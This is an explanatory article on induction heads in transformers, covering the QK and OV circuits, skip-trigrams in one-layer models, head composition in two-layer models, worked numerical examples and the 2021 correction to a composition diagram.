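# Induction heads as the first major target of transformer circuit analysis

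## Transformers, circuits and in-context learning: the background

An induction head is a small component of a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) that continues repeated text. If a passage contains "Mr Dursley" and "Mr" appears again some sentences later, an induction head at the second "Mr" attends to the earlier "Dursley" and raises the probability that the model assigns to "Dursley" as the next word. The same head works on pairs of words that never appeared together in the training data, because its rule depends on repetition, not on particular words. The rule is [A][B] … [A] → [B], where A and B stand for any two pieces of text.

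Two papers from the AI company Anthropic made induction heads known. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (22 December 2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described them in two-layer toy models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (8 March 2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues went much further and hypothesized that these heads might account for most of the ability of large language models to use earlier text in predicting later text. Olsson and colleagues called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Both papers use the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, which introduces the Dursleys, as a test passage.

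The two papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. A circuit is a set of connected model components that carry out an identifiable computation. The induction head and its partner in an earlier layer were the first major circuit researchers studied in transformer language models. Research continues, and a 2026 page on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website that carries both papers, includes an analysis of a "fuzzy" induction head that responds to matching sounds at the ends of lines of verse.

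### What a transformer computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The splits can look arbitrary. "Ralph" is typically one token when a space precedes it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it becomes "R" and "alph". "Dursley" also takes several tokens, so an induction head completes it piece by piece, starting with "D".

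At each position in the text, the model produces one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one, and training adjusts the model's weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. The measure of error is the loss, which for a single token is

$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats and a probability of one tenth costs 2.30. Differences in average loss are easier to picture as ratios: a fall of 0.4 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct token has risen by a factor of about 1.5.

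The residual stream is a vector at each token position that carries information from the input tokens to the logits. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token at that position. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection and adds its output back in. The stream does no processing itself, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. What one layer adds stays available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models (768 in the small models that Olsson and colleagues trained) and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different components can use different subspaces without much interference.

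Attention heads move information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. Each head multiplies the stream vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. To decide how much position $i$ attends to position $j$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$. In the models at issue here $j$ can only be $i$ itself or an earlier position. Softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, which form the head's attention pattern. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the stream:

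$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues emphasized that this formula separates a head into two parts that can be studied independently. The query and key matrices, which they named the QK circuit, determine where the head attends. The value and output matrices, which they named the OV circuit, determine how attending there affects the output. In the Dursley example, the QK circuit places attention on "Dursley" and the OV circuit converts that attention into a higher logit for "Dursley". For the QK circuit to do this, the key at "Dursley" must carry information about the "Mr" before it, which an earlier head, the previous-token head, must have copied there.

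An ordinary transformer alternates attention layers with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and projects the result back into the stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out and studied attention-only models. They did so partly because attention heads posed problems that nobody had faced in vision networks, and partly because they had made little progress with MLP neurons. They called the omission a major weakness of the work. GPT-3, a typical large model of the period, had 96 layers with MLPs throughout, so the toy models were considerably simpler than the models in use.

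Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing it and seeing what changes. Olsson and colleagues compare this to knocking out a gene. The simplest form replaces a head's output with zeros and lets everything downstream change in response. The Olsson team relied mainly on a second form, which takes two runs. They first record every attention pattern, then zero the head and force all the other heads to use their recorded patterns. This isolates what the head contributes to later outputs, deliberately ignoring its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore show little effect under this test even when an induction head depends on it. Other researchers replace a component's output with its average over many texts rather than zeros, which removes the information specific to one text while keeping the activations in a normal range.

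### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to predict later text better, with no change to its weights. Researchers have measured it in two quite different ways, and a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

The better-known sense of in-context learning comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They put worked examples of a task in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by one unsolved case, and scored the model's answer. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into a window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction and no examples (zero-shot), 68.0% with one example and 71.2%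 with several (few-shot). The examples added just under seven points, so most of the few-shot accuracy on this benchmark reflects what the model could already do without them. On most of the tasks studied, accuracy rose with the number of examples, and the advantage of few-shot over zero-shot prompting often grew with model size. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

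The other sense goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They mainly measured loss averaged over a context of 1,024 tokens, but also reported it for tokens at particular positions. In ordinary text, later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones have established the language, subject and names. The size of this drop in loss shows how much the model uses the context, whatever the text is about, but it also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that loss declines regularly with position for language and video frames, following a power law plus a constant. Images show no such trend, and their loss is largest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. Comparing models by this drop therefore only makes sense on the same text.

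Olsson and colleagues chose the second sense, falling loss, because it covers every way in which a model adapts to its context and does not require researchers to pick a set of tasks. They acknowledged that the measure does not isolate any specific behaviour. They also argued that the choice did not entirely exclude few-shot learning, because they could examine a couple of classic few-shot cases separately.

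They reduced the idea to one number, the token-loss difference:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ is the average loss at the 50th token and $L_{500}$ the average loss at the 500th. Higher values are better, and a value of 0.4 means that the model's average loss is 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. The original paper calls this quantity the "in-context learning score". Its formal definition subtracts in the opposite order, which makes the score negative, but its discussion of the results uses the positive version. The researchers computed the losses for every model on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens. The 500th token is near the end of each passage, and by the 50th a reader could already tell the language and type of document. They described both positions as somewhat arbitrary and found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

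Because the score is a difference between two losses, a model that got worse at the 50th token and stayed the same at the 500th would score higher. More surprisingly, Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same value at the end of training, about 0.4 nats, in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its lead within the first ten tokens, before the measurement starts. They suggest that an improvement of 0.4 nats may be harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, but they do not claim to know why the figures match so closely. Few-shot accuracy, by contrast, rose steeply with model size in Brown and colleagues' experiments. The token-loss difference therefore barely reflects whatever makes large models better than small ones at learning from examples, and a correct explanation of it could still leave much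 of few-shot learning unexplained.

### Vision circuits and studies of attention

The idea of a circuit came from work on images. The Circuits thread, a series of articles that began in 2020 in the online journal Distill, set out to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies pictures. Its contributors worked out what individual neurons respond to, such as curves at a certain angle, and then examined the weights between neurons to see how the network builds one feature from others. Convolutional networks suit this method because the weights connecting two neurons form a small grid laid out by relative position in the image, so a researcher can see that one curve detector excites another along the tangent of the curve. The thread also proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks develop the same features and circuits. If that is also true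 of language models, studying a toy model is a reasonable way to start understanding a large one.

Elhage and colleagues thought the approach needed substantial rethinking before it could work on language. Convolutional networks have nothing like an attention head. Where a head attends depends on two positions at once, through the product of a query and a key, whereas the vision work had mostly dealt with linear weights between neurons. The residual stream posed another problem, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is thus no particular reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful, so inspecting units one at a time, as the vision researchers had, works poorly there. MLP neurons, which had seemed best suited to the old method, proved hard to interpret. Because the stream is linear,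 however, the researchers could multiply out the weights and trace separate paths from input token to output logit.

Other researchers had been studying attention heads in language models for years. Llion Jones published visualisations of attention patterns in 2017, and by 2019 several groups were asking whether particular heads follow grammatical relations. Much of this work concerned BERT, a Google model that learns by restoring missing words from the text on both sides of the gap. Elhage and colleagues credited these studies as forerunners and said their own 2021 paper differed mainly in its goal, which was to give an end-to-end mechanistic account rather than an empirical description of attention patterns. They also worked on models that, unlike BERT, predict the next token from earlier text alone.

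The distinction matters because an attention pattern can mislead. It shows which positions a head attends to, but not how the head selects them or what it does to the output. Previous-token heads are an example. Olsson and colleagues note that researchers already widely accepted that these heads form in many transformer language models, citing two of the 2019 studies. One half of the induction circuit was therefore familiar before anyone had described the whole. But a head that attends one token back looks unremarkable on its own, and its pattern gives no hint that a head in a later layer needs its output to find the right place in the text. Elhage and colleagues could trace that dependence through the weights, but to do so they had to start with transformers of two layers or fewer, whereas the BERT studies had examined a full-size working model.

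## The one-layer model: copying without matching the earlier context

Elhage and colleagues studied two models too simple to contain induction heads before turning to induction heads themselves. A transformer with no layers can use only the current token to predict the next one. Adding one attention layer lets the model use earlier tokens as well. Most heads in that layer copy, which means they attend to an earlier token that could plausibly come next, given patterns learned from the training data, and raise its probability. These heads don't use what came before the earlier token, which is the information an induction head relies on.

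### From zero layers to one

Let $t_i$ be a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the token at position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ converts $t_i$ into a residual stream vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts a stream vector into logits. In a zero-layer model nothing happens in between, so the logits at position $i$ are

$$T(t)_i = W_U W_E\, t_i$$

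The product $W_U W_E$ is a square table with a row and a column for every token. Its "Barack" column lists the logits for each token that could come after "Barack". Since the model has no access to other positions, this table can at best approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. It can't match them exactly because the residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. The name "unembedding" is slightly misleading, because if $W_U$ reversed $W_E$, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

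The same product appears in the equation for every larger transformer, because the current token's embedding always reaches the output through the residual stream. Elhage's team call this route the direct path. In larger models it often supplies bigrams that more general rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Models with MLP layers also predict bigrams by other routes. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched models of up to a billion parameters for a small set of weights that could still predict bigrams when all other weights were set to zero. About 10 million weights, not counting the embeddings, were enough at every model size, and the first MLP layer held the largest share. The direct path therefore has a simple role in the toy models partly because they lack MLP layers.

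In a one-layer model, each head adds its output to the stream before the unembedding. Let $W_{OV}^h$ stand for $W_O^h W_V^h$, the output and value matrices of head $h$ multiplied together. The logits are then

$$T(t)_i = W_U\Big(W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_j\Big)$$

and multiplying out the bracket gives

$$T(t)_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

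This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for each route from the input to the logits. One term is for the direct path, and each head adds another. Elhage and colleagues used this algebra, which they did not present as new, to interpret the weights of a trained model. The equation omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer. They folded it into the neighbouring weights, except for a factor that varies with the input.

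### Reading skip-trigrams from the weights

The matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ is the head's OV circuit written in terms of tokens. Each column stands for a source token (one the head attends to) and each row for a possible next token. Each entry is the change in that next token's logit when the head attends only to that source token.

The QK circuit has a similar form. Substituting the embeddings into the dot product of query and key gives

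$$\big(W_Q^h W_E\, t_i\big)^\top \big(W_K^h W_E\, t_j\big) = t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

where $W_{QK}^h$ is $(W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h$. The matrix in the middle of the right-hand side again has one row and one column per vocabulary token. Rows stand for the destination token (the current one) and columns for the source. The formula omits position. The models add a position signal just before they compute queries and keys, so a head can prefer, say, the previous token whatever that token is. A few heads in the one-layer models do work mainly by position, including one that attends to either the current or the previous token.

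Together the two matrices describe three-token patterns of the form source … destination → output, which Elhage's team call skip-trigrams. One example is "keep … in → mind", where any amount of text can lie between "keep" and "in". A high score in the "in" row and "keep" column of the QK matrix means that the head attends to an earlier "keep" when the current token is "in". A high value in the "mind" row and "keep" column of the OV matrix means that this attention raises the logit of "mind".

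The largest entries include many such patterns. For example, "Israel … K → nes" forms the start of "Knesset", the Israeli parliament. Schoeninger (2023) lists others from the 2021 paper's figures, such as "Back … and → forth" and a Python pattern in which a comma after `open` leads to `rb` or `wb`, the codes for reading or writing a file. The researchers could look these up in the weights without running the model, so they described a one-layer model as a bigram model combined with several skip-trigram models, one for each head.

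Elhage and colleagues qualify that description in a footnote. The attention weights at each position must sum to one, so more attention to one source token means less for the others. Suppose "keep" is the only earlier token that a head scores highly, and then a token with a score 3 points higher appears. The new token gets about 20 times as much attention as "keep" ($e^3 \approx 20$), and the push towards "mind" nearly disappears, although no entry in either matrix has changed. The matrices give the strength of each skip-trigram in isolation, but its effect in a particular text also depends on the other tokens present. Because the weights are normalized, adding a constant to a whole row of the QK matrix leaves the attention pattern unchanged, so scores in different rows are not directly comparable.

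### Copying heads

In many of the strongest skip-trigrams, the source and output are the same token. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in the one-layer models use a very large share of their capacity for this kind of copying. The OV circuit raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. The QK circuit restricts attention to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one. In a LaTeX document, for instance, a head can attend from a backslash to an earlier "lambda" and predict "lambda" again, since a symbol name is likely to come after a backslash.

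The researchers called this a very primitive form of in-context learning. Suppose a passage mentions "Michelle Obama" and later reaches the word "President". A copying head may attend to "Obama" because surnames often follow "President" in the training data. The "Michelle" before "Obama" does not affect this. An induction head would need an earlier "President" just before "Obama", and a single layer cannot readily check for one because each key reflects only the token at its own position. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares skip-trigrams to a massive lookup table, since the model must learn separately which earlier tokens are useful for each current token.

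Words that the tokenizer splits in some contexts but not others, such as "Ralph", are a partial exception. Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and predict "alph". This resembles induction because the model completes a word that appeared earlier in the text. But the head has to learn the link between "R" and "Ralph" in training, and it would need to learn a separate link for every other name.

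### The eigenvalue test

Inspecting the largest entries by eye does not establish how common copying is, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would identify a copying head. They settled on the eigenvalues of the OV matrix. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line:

$$M v = \lambda v$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the stretching factor, and $v$ is a weighted mixture of tokens. If $\lambda$ is a positive real number, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. The mixture might cover all the ways of capitalising one word, or have positive weights on plural words and negative weights on singular ones, so that plurals make other plurals more likely and singulars less likely.

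A random matrix would have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many would be complex numbers. In the one-layer model, most heads had mainly positive eigenvalues, and by this measure 10 of the 12 were significantly copying. The researchers reached the same conclusion by reading the weights themselves. The calculation takes little compute because each head works in 64 dimensions, and a 64-by-64 matrix yields all the nonzero eigenvalues of the 50,000-by-50,000 one.

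Positive eigenvalues do not prove that every token promotes itself, however. A made-up vocabulary of two tokens, X and Y, is enough to show why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The left column shows that attending to X lowers the logit of X by 1 and raises that of Y by 3. The head suppresses X even though both eigenvalues of $M$, 1 and 2, are positive. This can happen because the eigenvectors, $(1, -1)$ and $(2, -3)$, are far from perpendicular. The vector for X is $(1, 0) = 3(1, -1) - (2, -3)$, and $M$ doubles the part being subtracted.

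If all the eigenvalues of an OV matrix are positive, tokens raise their own logits on average, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are each token's effect on its own logit. Elhage's team described such matrices as copying "on average" and treated the eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not proof. They also tried other tests, including the diagonal itself and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These gave similar results, but the team didn't consider any of them a fully robust definition of copying. In slightly larger models, they had seen heads that pass on gender, number or tense from nearby words, which is copying in a meaningful sense even though no particular token gets repeated.

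Later work has used both approaches. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) repeats the eigenvalue test for detecting copying heads. *Copy Suppression* (2023) uses the diagonal to study one head in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. It tests whether the head attends to earlier copies of the token the model is about to predict, and finds that the diagonal entry is the largest in 95.72% of the rows of the QK matrix. The analysis had to replace the raw embeddings on the source side with the output of the first MLP layer, and even then the matrix did not fully reproduce the head's behaviour. Expanded matrices thus remain useful in a full transformer, but they no longer follow exactly from the model's equation as they do in the attention-only case.

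### Why "keep … in mind" also produces "keep … in bay"

The expanded matrices also explain a type of mistake that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors and called them bugs.

The cause is the division of labour within the head. A skip-trigram relates three tokens, but each matrix covers only two of them. If $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the output, the head can represent only something like

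$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

The QK factor $f_1$ makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep". The OV factor $f_2$ raises both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", regardless of which word the attention came from. The direct path can favour "mind" after "in", but it does so whether or not the text contains "keep". The researchers thought the arrangement was probably still a worthwhile tradeoff for the model overall, but they did not measure how much it adds to the loss.

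The limit applies to a single head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal research notes, describes small one-layer models trained on skip-trigrams that conflict in this way. When there were more of these skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that two heads can represent many such skip-trigrams with no loss.

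In the solution for the "keep" example, one head always attends to the current token, raising the score of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". The other head cancels these increases exactly unless "keep" appears earlier, in which case it attends to "keep" instead and contributes nothing. The correct word therefore gets a higher score only when "keep" is present. This method depends on tokens competing for attention, which the skip-trigram description leaves out, and neither head's matrices contain the pattern "keep … in → mind". In the trained models the division was less neat, and each head handled some of the skip-trigrams. Even so, these toy models show that studying one head at a time can miss what the heads do together.

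### Is a one-layer model fully understood?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that whether they understood the one-layer model depends on what one means by understanding. They compared their grasp of it to understanding a giant linear regression, or a large database and what it means to query it. In their view no algorithmic mystery remained, because every weight now had a meaning in terms of tokens. But the expanded matrices have far too many entries for anyone to hold in their head. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries. Twelve heads with two matrices each make 60 billion, several hundred times the number of weights in the model. Individual entries can also mislead. A head may have a zero where one would expect a large value because another head already produces that effect. The researchers hoped that decomposing the matrices in some way would give a shorter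 account, but they did not have one.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested how much a short explanation of a model can guarantee about its performance in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 attention-only models, each with one layer and one head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned to attend more to larger numbers, with attention rising by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and the OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to.

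The researchers then used this explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Checking all 16.8 million possible inputs requires no explanation and gives the true average accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that treats the direct path, QK circuit and OV circuit separately takes about four million times less computation and guarantees 95.3%. A proof that uses more of the explanation cuts the computation by about another factor of 16, but guarantees only 70.2%. The guarantee weakens because a proof must allow for the worst case in everything the explanation omits, and small irregularities in the weights add up. Even for a model with one head and 64 possible tokens, a correct description of the algorithm is far from a complete account of the weights.

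More recent work raises doubts about whether the individual head is the right unit for a summary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces, trained so that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination with little effect on the output. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads. Even attending to the previous token, which a single head seems to do in the toy models, is spread over several heads in this model.

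## The two-layer model: how an induction head works

A head in a second attention layer can use information that a first-layer head has moved. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use this mainly to build induction heads. The second layer matters because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the second A in "A B … A" share no information at first.

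### Why a single layer struggles

Compare the sequences "A B D C A" and "D B A C A". A model that continues repeated text should predict B after "A B D C A", because B followed the earlier A, and C after "D B A C A". Suppose the model has one head with no information about position. Its output at the final A is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s(A,\,t_j)}\, v(t_j)}{\sum_j e^{s(A,\,t_j)}}$$

where $s(A, t_j)$ is the attention score between the final A and the token at position $j$, and $v(t_j)$ is what the head moves from there. Both sequences contain two As, a B, a C and a D, and the order of the terms makes no difference to a sum. The head therefore gives the same output for both sequences and must be wrong about at least one of them. Extra heads of the same kind don't help.

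Position information lets the layer tell these two sequences apart, because an A at position 1 and an A at position 3 have different keys. But Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that even with position information, a one-layer transformer must be larger to solve the general task on longer inputs. Their version of the task requires the model to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier copy of the current token. For a model with $h$ heads, $m$ embedding dimensions and $p$ bits of numerical precision, the product $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length, $n$.

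The proof uses the transformer to send messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits. Bob has a number $i$ and wants the $i$-th bit, but only Alice can send anything. Since she doesn't know $i$, she must send at least $k$ bits. Suppose they build an input for the transformer by alternating tokens, with Bob's token before each of Alice's bits. Bob writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the input ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the input is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The correct next token is 0, the bit Bob wanted.

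In a one-layer model, each head's output is a ratio of two sums over positions, as in the formula above. Alice can compute her positions' share of both sums without knowing Bob's tokens. She sends those shares using a number of bits proportional to $hmp$, and Bob adds his own and computes the model's answer. If $hmp$ were much smaller than $k$, Alice would have conveyed $k$ bits in a message too short to hold them. This argument fails with a second layer, because the keys at Alice's positions can then depend on the tokens Bob placed before them.

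A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and precision that grows only logarithmically with $n$. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) gave an explicit construction with one head in each layer. Bietti and colleagues also had difficulty training one-layer models on a version of the task that two-layer models could learn.

The theorem does not by itself explain why the one-layer models in the 2021 paper lack induction heads. A model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision has an $hmp$ of about 147,000, and those models read at most 2,048 tokens, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution. But Sanford and colleagues allowed any function to turn the attention output into an answer, whereas the toy models have only a linear unembedding. For such a model, the more direct obstacle is that no key contains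 the preceding token.

### Three ways for heads to combine

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that contains the token embedding plus everything the first layer added. At position $j$ that is

$$x_j = W_E\, t_j + \sum_{h} \sum_{k \le j} A^h_{jk}\, W_{OV}^h W_E\, t_k$$

with the inner sum running over the positions that first-layer head $h$ can attend to. The second-layer head multiplies this vector by its query, key and value matrices, and each matrix can pick up a first-layer head's output. Elhage and colleagues call the three cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition.

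V-composition changes what a head moves. If a first-layer head copies information from position 3 to position 7, and a second-layer head copies it from there to position 12, the pair behaves like one head that attends from 12 to 3. Elhage's team call the pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its output-value matrix is the product $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. For example, two previous-token heads in a row would give a virtual head that attends two tokens back. With 12 heads per layer, there are 144 such pairs.

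Q-composition and K-composition change where a head attends, and no product of two patterns can reproduce their effect. The attention score between current position $i$ and source position $j$ is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$. Substituting the expression for $x_j$ and multiplying out gives several terms, including

$$t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E\big)\, t_j \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{k \le j} A^h_{jk}\; t_i^\top \big(W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_k$$

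The term on the left compares the current token with the source token, exactly as in a one-layer model. The sum on the right is K-composition, and it compares the current token with whatever tokens a first-layer head attended to from the source position. (The remaining terms cover Q-composition and combinations of the two.) If the first-layer head is a previous-token head, nearly all its attention from $j$ falls on $j-1$, and its part of the sum reduces to

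$$t_i^\top M\, t_{j-1}, \qquad M = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$$

If $M$ has large positive entries on its diagonal, the score is high whenever the token before the source position matches the current token, which is the condition an induction head needs. The source token $t_j$ doesn't appear in this term, so the match works for any B.

### The circuit in "A B C A"

The smallest useful example has four tokens. The numbers below are invented, but the steps are the ones that Elhage and colleagues described.

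The previous-token head acts first. At each position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the current position's vector. This adds "the previous token was A" to the vector at position 2, "the previous token was B" at position 3 and "the previous token was C" at position 4. The vector at position 2 still contains B, because the head writes to a different subspace of the stream.

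At position 4, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head wrote, so only position 2 matches. Suppose a match scores 5 and every other position scores 0.

| Position | Token | Previous token | Match score | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
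| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

The attention weights come from softmax. Since $e^5$ is about 148.4 and $e^0$ is 1, position 2 receives $148.4/(148.4+3)$, or 98%.

The OV circuit then copies the token at position 2 by raising the logit of B. It reads the token itself, not the stored information about its predecessor. If full attention to a token raises that token's logit by 4, B gains about 3.92, A gains 0.05 and C gains 0.03. In a vocabulary of only A, B, C and D, all equally likely beforehand, the probability of B rises from 25% to about 94%.

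A match score of 5 would be too weak in a long text. With 2,047 other positions scoring 0, position 2 would receive only 6.8% of the attention, and getting back to 98% would take a score of about 11.5. The required score grows with the logarithm of the length, which is consistent with the modest precision that the two-layer construction needs. Matches can also conflict. In "A B A C A", both B and C follow an earlier A, so each gets about 49.5% of the attention and the head promotes both. In the formal task that Sanford and colleagues studied, only C, the more recent continuation, would be correct, but this minimal circuit does not favour it.

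If the current token has not appeared before, softmax still forces the head to attend somewhere. Elhage and colleagues observed that their induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so the head adds almost nothing to the output. To avoid mistaking this attention for something important, they displayed attention patterns weighted by the size of the value vector at each source position.

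An induction head bases its prediction on B having followed A earlier in the text. It can therefore predict B more confidently than a one-layer copying head can, and its prediction depends less on how closely the text resembles the training data.

### Random tokens and the signs of the weights

Elhage's team analysed one two-layer model in detail. One of its first-layer heads attended mostly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the token two positions back. Several second-layer heads appeared to be induction heads that relied on this first-layer head. Most of the other heads were not substantially involved in composition, so the researchers treated them as a larger collection of skip-trigram heads.

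The opening of Harry Potter is a weak test of this account, since a head might attend to the right name from ordinary word statistics. The researchers sampled tokens uniformly at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The model had seen nothing like this in training and could not use what it had learned about which words go together. In the repeats, the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues later defined induction heads by this kind of behaviour.

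This shows what the heads do but doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism, so the researchers went back to the weights. If the theory is right, an induction head's OV matrix should copy, and the K-composition matrix $M$ should match each token with itself. Both matrices should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, the same test the team had used to find copying heads in the one-layer model. They plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of its two matrices were, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive.

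The researchers considered whether this eigenvalue evidence was circular, because they had first picked out these heads for their strong K-composition. They answered that strong composition does not have to be positive, since a large matrix $M$ could also lower the score when two tokens match, and that it implies nothing about the OV matrix. Positive eigenvalues are not proof, as the one-layer analysis had shown, but it is hard to see why the same heads would score so high on both measures if they were doing something else.

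The researchers also checked whether they had missed an important role for virtual attention heads. Each one looked weak, but 144 weak effects could add up. To measure the total effect, they first ran the model and saved all its attention patterns. In a second run, they forced the heads to use those patterns and stored the heads' outputs without adding them to the stream, which left only the direct path. In a third run, they added the stored outputs to the stream, which included each head's individual effect, and stored the new outputs that the heads produced. In a fourth run, they added those new outputs instead, which also included the effect of the virtual heads. The loss barely improved between the third and fourth runs. Most of the benefit of attention came from individual heads, especially those in the second layer.

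This result concerns only V-composition, because every run used the saved attention patterns. Virtual heads may also matter more in larger models, as Elhage and colleagues suspected.

Later experiments found the same arrangement elsewhere. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), a two-layer model learns a synthetic copying task with previous-token heads in its first layer and induction heads in its second. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether induction depends on previous-token heads by removing them from two public models with about a billion parameters each. Removing eight such heads from Pythia 1B cut its accuracy on synthetic induction from 4.05% to zero, while removing a matched random set left it at 4.40%. In OLMo 1B, removing nine cut accuracy from 1.00% to zero, while random removal raised it to 2.20%. The theory predicts these drops, but accuracy started so low that the test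 could show little else.

### The 2021 correction

After publication, the Anthropic researchers found a bug that affected one diagram in the 2021 paper. The diagram showed how strongly each second-layer head composed with each first-layer head. For K-composition, the intended measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}$$

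where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The researchers subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shape.

To speed up the calculation, their software library changed the order of the matrices in the product. That is a legitimate trick for eigenvalues, because $AB$ and $BA$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, but it does not work for the norm. For example, take

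$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $AB$ is all zeros, with norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$, with norm 1. Both products have only zero eigenvalues, so computing the eigenvalues would not have revealed the mistake.

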